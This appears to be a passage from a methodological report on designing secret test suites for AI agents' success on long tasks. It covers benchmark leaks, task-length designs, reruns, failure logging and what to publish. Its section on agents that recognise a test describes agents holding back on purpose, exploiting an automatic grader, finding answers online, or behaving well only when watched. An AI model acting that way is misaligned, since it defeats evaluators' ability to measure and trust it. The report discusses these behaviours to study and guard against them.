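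The researchers also gave agents altered versions of 89 familiar coding tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The altered tasks may also have been harder, so these drops don't measure the effect of leaks alone.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* proposes rescoring models that recite test questions, with every leaked question marked wrong. Across 20 benchmarks, this lowered ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's average score from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last of four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. The corrected score may be too low, since a model might have answered some leaked questions correctly without having seen them, but it also misses leaks that the model didn't recite.

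In the invented test, marking three leaked passes as failures would halve the success rate at 16 hours, from 15% to 7.5%. Leaks especially distort the results for long tasks because few agents pass them, so a few leaked passes make up a large share of the successes.

A task can also leak during the test. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes agents that find answers on the live web, which inflates scores even on tests that were not in any model's training data. If its tasks draw on real projects, the laboratory should block internet access or record every page the agent opens. OpenAI suggests protecting task files with passwords and adding canary strings, unique markers that help developers filter the files out of training data.

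### Agents that recognise a test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. Individual models rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each company's family, the newest model did best.

The researchers asked the models directly, so the scores are closer to an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. The scores also don't show whether a model acts on what it notices, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, finds that the ability to detect a test and a change in safety behaviour can diverge substantially. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study where reasoning models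 behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

The direction of the error depends on what the test measures. In an ability test like the invented one, an agent might hold back, which would make the estimated half-life too short. It might instead exploit its knowledge that an automatic grader will check the work, which would make the estimate too long. In a safety test, an agent might behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it has worked out that its actions have no real consequences.

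Li and colleagues recommend publishing how detectable a test is along with its results. The laboratory could mix its 120 transcripts with records of real work and ask a fresh copy of the agent to sort them. The real records should come from the same family of models, because Li and colleagues found that how much a transcript looks like a test depends partly on which model wrote it. Low accuracy would be reassuring if the agent answered honestly. High accuracy would show that the agent could have behaved differently in the test, but not that it did.

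### Spreading tasks over lengths

The laboratory needs tasks of more than one length because it isn't certain that the failure rate is constant. If it were certain, it would make all 120 tasks about 12 hours long, which would lower the standard error from 0.020 to 0.015. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) warns that a plan with a single test point may not find the point the experimenter is looking for.

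The best plan for estimating both parameters of a curve uses tasks of two lengths. Karvanen (2008), in *Approximate cost-efficient sequential designs for binary response models*, gives the failure probability for each length. For a Weibull curve, half the tasks should have a 23% chance of failure and half a 93% chance. For a log-logistic curve, the figures are 18% and 82%. On the curves fitted above, the lengths are 1.6 and 23 hours for the Weibull and 1.3 and 15 hours for the log-logistic.

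The laboratory's third group, at 4 hours, is worth the extra tasks because testing at only two lengths can't show that the curve has the wrong shape. If the Weibull curve is right, the plan's 120 tasks, 40 at each of 1, 4 and 16 hours, are about as informative as 102 tasks in the best two-length plan.

Long tasks are expensive to write and to time. The 120 tasks represent 840 hours of human work, 640 of them in the 16-hour tasks. If the hazard is constant, a 16-hour task provides five times as much information about the rate as a 1-hour task, but only a third as much per hour of human work. A laboratory that is confident that the hazard is constant should therefore use shorter tasks, but one that needs to know how the agent performs on 16-hour tasks has to include them.

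Engineers include such costs in their plans. *One-Shot Device Testing Data Analysis under Logistic-Exponential Lifetimes* (2022) chooses inspection times that minimize a weighted sum of the uncertainty in the estimates and the expected number of failed devices. In *EM‐based likelihood inference for one‐shot device test data under log‐normal lifetimes*, Balakrishnan and Castilla (2022) design accelerated tests to fit a fixed budget. A plan for secret tasks should count every task used as a loss, because running a task exposes it whether the agent passes or fails.

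If the main question is about 64-hour work, the laboratory needs some 64-hour tasks. With 40 of them, the chance of at least one success is about 1% under the constant hazard, 6% under the Weibull curve and 74% under the log-logistic curve. A single success would therefore be strong evidence against the constant hazard. Forty 5-minute tasks would not distinguish the curves, because all three predict less than one failure.

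Because all these plans depend on a guess about the agent's ability, Karvanen too recommends testing in stages, each large enough to justify the interruption. The laboratory could begin with ten tasks at each length and assign the other 90 by a rule it wrote down beforehand.

### Second runs

Running a task a second time takes only computing time and doesn't expose another secret, as a new task would. Second runs are therefore worthwhile if tasks are scarce and the laboratory can restore the starting state.

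The 4-hour tasks are the best ones to run a second time because the agent passes about half of them. If all 40 were equally hard for the agent, it would pass about 12 of them twice, and if it always or never solved each task, it would pass 22 twice. For the 16-hour tasks, the two figures are closer together, at 1 and 6.

The laboratory should rerun all 40 tasks, or a random sample, on a different day. Rerunning only the failures would give the agent a second chance at hard tasks without checking whether it would fail any easy ones the second time. Discarding tasks after seeing the results can be just as harmful. In an example Zhao calculated, dropping the tasks that every model or no model solves raises the estimate of 1/k to 1.69 when the true value is 1, which falsely suggests a falling hazard.

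### Logging failure times

To measure failure times in human-hours, the laboratory needs milestones that a skilled person reaches after, say, 4, 8 and 12 hours of a 16-hour task. It can then check which milestones each run reached and whether the work was still sound.

If the laboratory knew exactly when each of the 58 failures occurred, the standard error of its estimate of a constant failure rate would fall only from 0.020 to about 0.017. Failure times are more useful for checking whether the rate is constant. For the 40 long tasks, a constant rate predicts about 17 failures in the first quarter of a task's length, 10 in the second, 6 in the third and 3 in the last. If most of the 34 observed failures came in the last quarter, the laboratory could rule out a constant rate.

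Milestones can also be used to check the prefix assumption. If a 16-hour task begins like a 4-hour task, the share of runs that fail in its first 4 hours should be about the same as the share that failed the 4-hour tasks, which was 18 of 40. Zhao suggests a stricter check, in which the agent attempts the same task cut off at several lengths.

The laboratory may not have the resources to read every log closely. Li and Li show that when the analyst assumes no particular curve, adding even some observed failure times to current status data makes estimates improve at the usual square-root rate instead of the slower cube-root rate. Both kinds of record must come from the same population, so the laboratory should choose at random which runs to read closely.

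The log should also record crashes, exhausted budgets and web pages opened.

### What to fix in advance

METR adjusts an agent's tools on a small development set of tasks before running a separate test set. The invented laboratory needs the same separation because it can't fix a badly configured agent halfway through a test it can use only once.

Before the first run, it should write down how it will draw the tasks, what counts as success, how much time and compute each run may use, and when the agent may start over after a crash. It should also choose its main curve and decide how to score any task found to have leaked. If it made these choices afterwards, it could pick whichever of the three curves gave the prediction it liked best at 64 hours.

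### What to publish with the results

- The number of tasks, families, runs and failures at each length, with intervals that allow for families.
- How the laboratory drew the tasks, and whether earlier results influenced the choice.
- Where the human times came from, and how many are estimates.
- The exact version of the agent, its tools and its limits on time and computing.
- The fitted curve, at least one alternative, and the range of lengths tested, with any prediction outside that range labelled as an extrapolation.
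- The checks for leaks and broken tasks, and the results with suspect tasks marked as failures.
- How easily the agent can tell the test from real use.
- Every crash, rerun, changed score and departure from the written plan.
- Which conclusions rest on repeated runs or observed failure times, and which on single pass-or-fail results.
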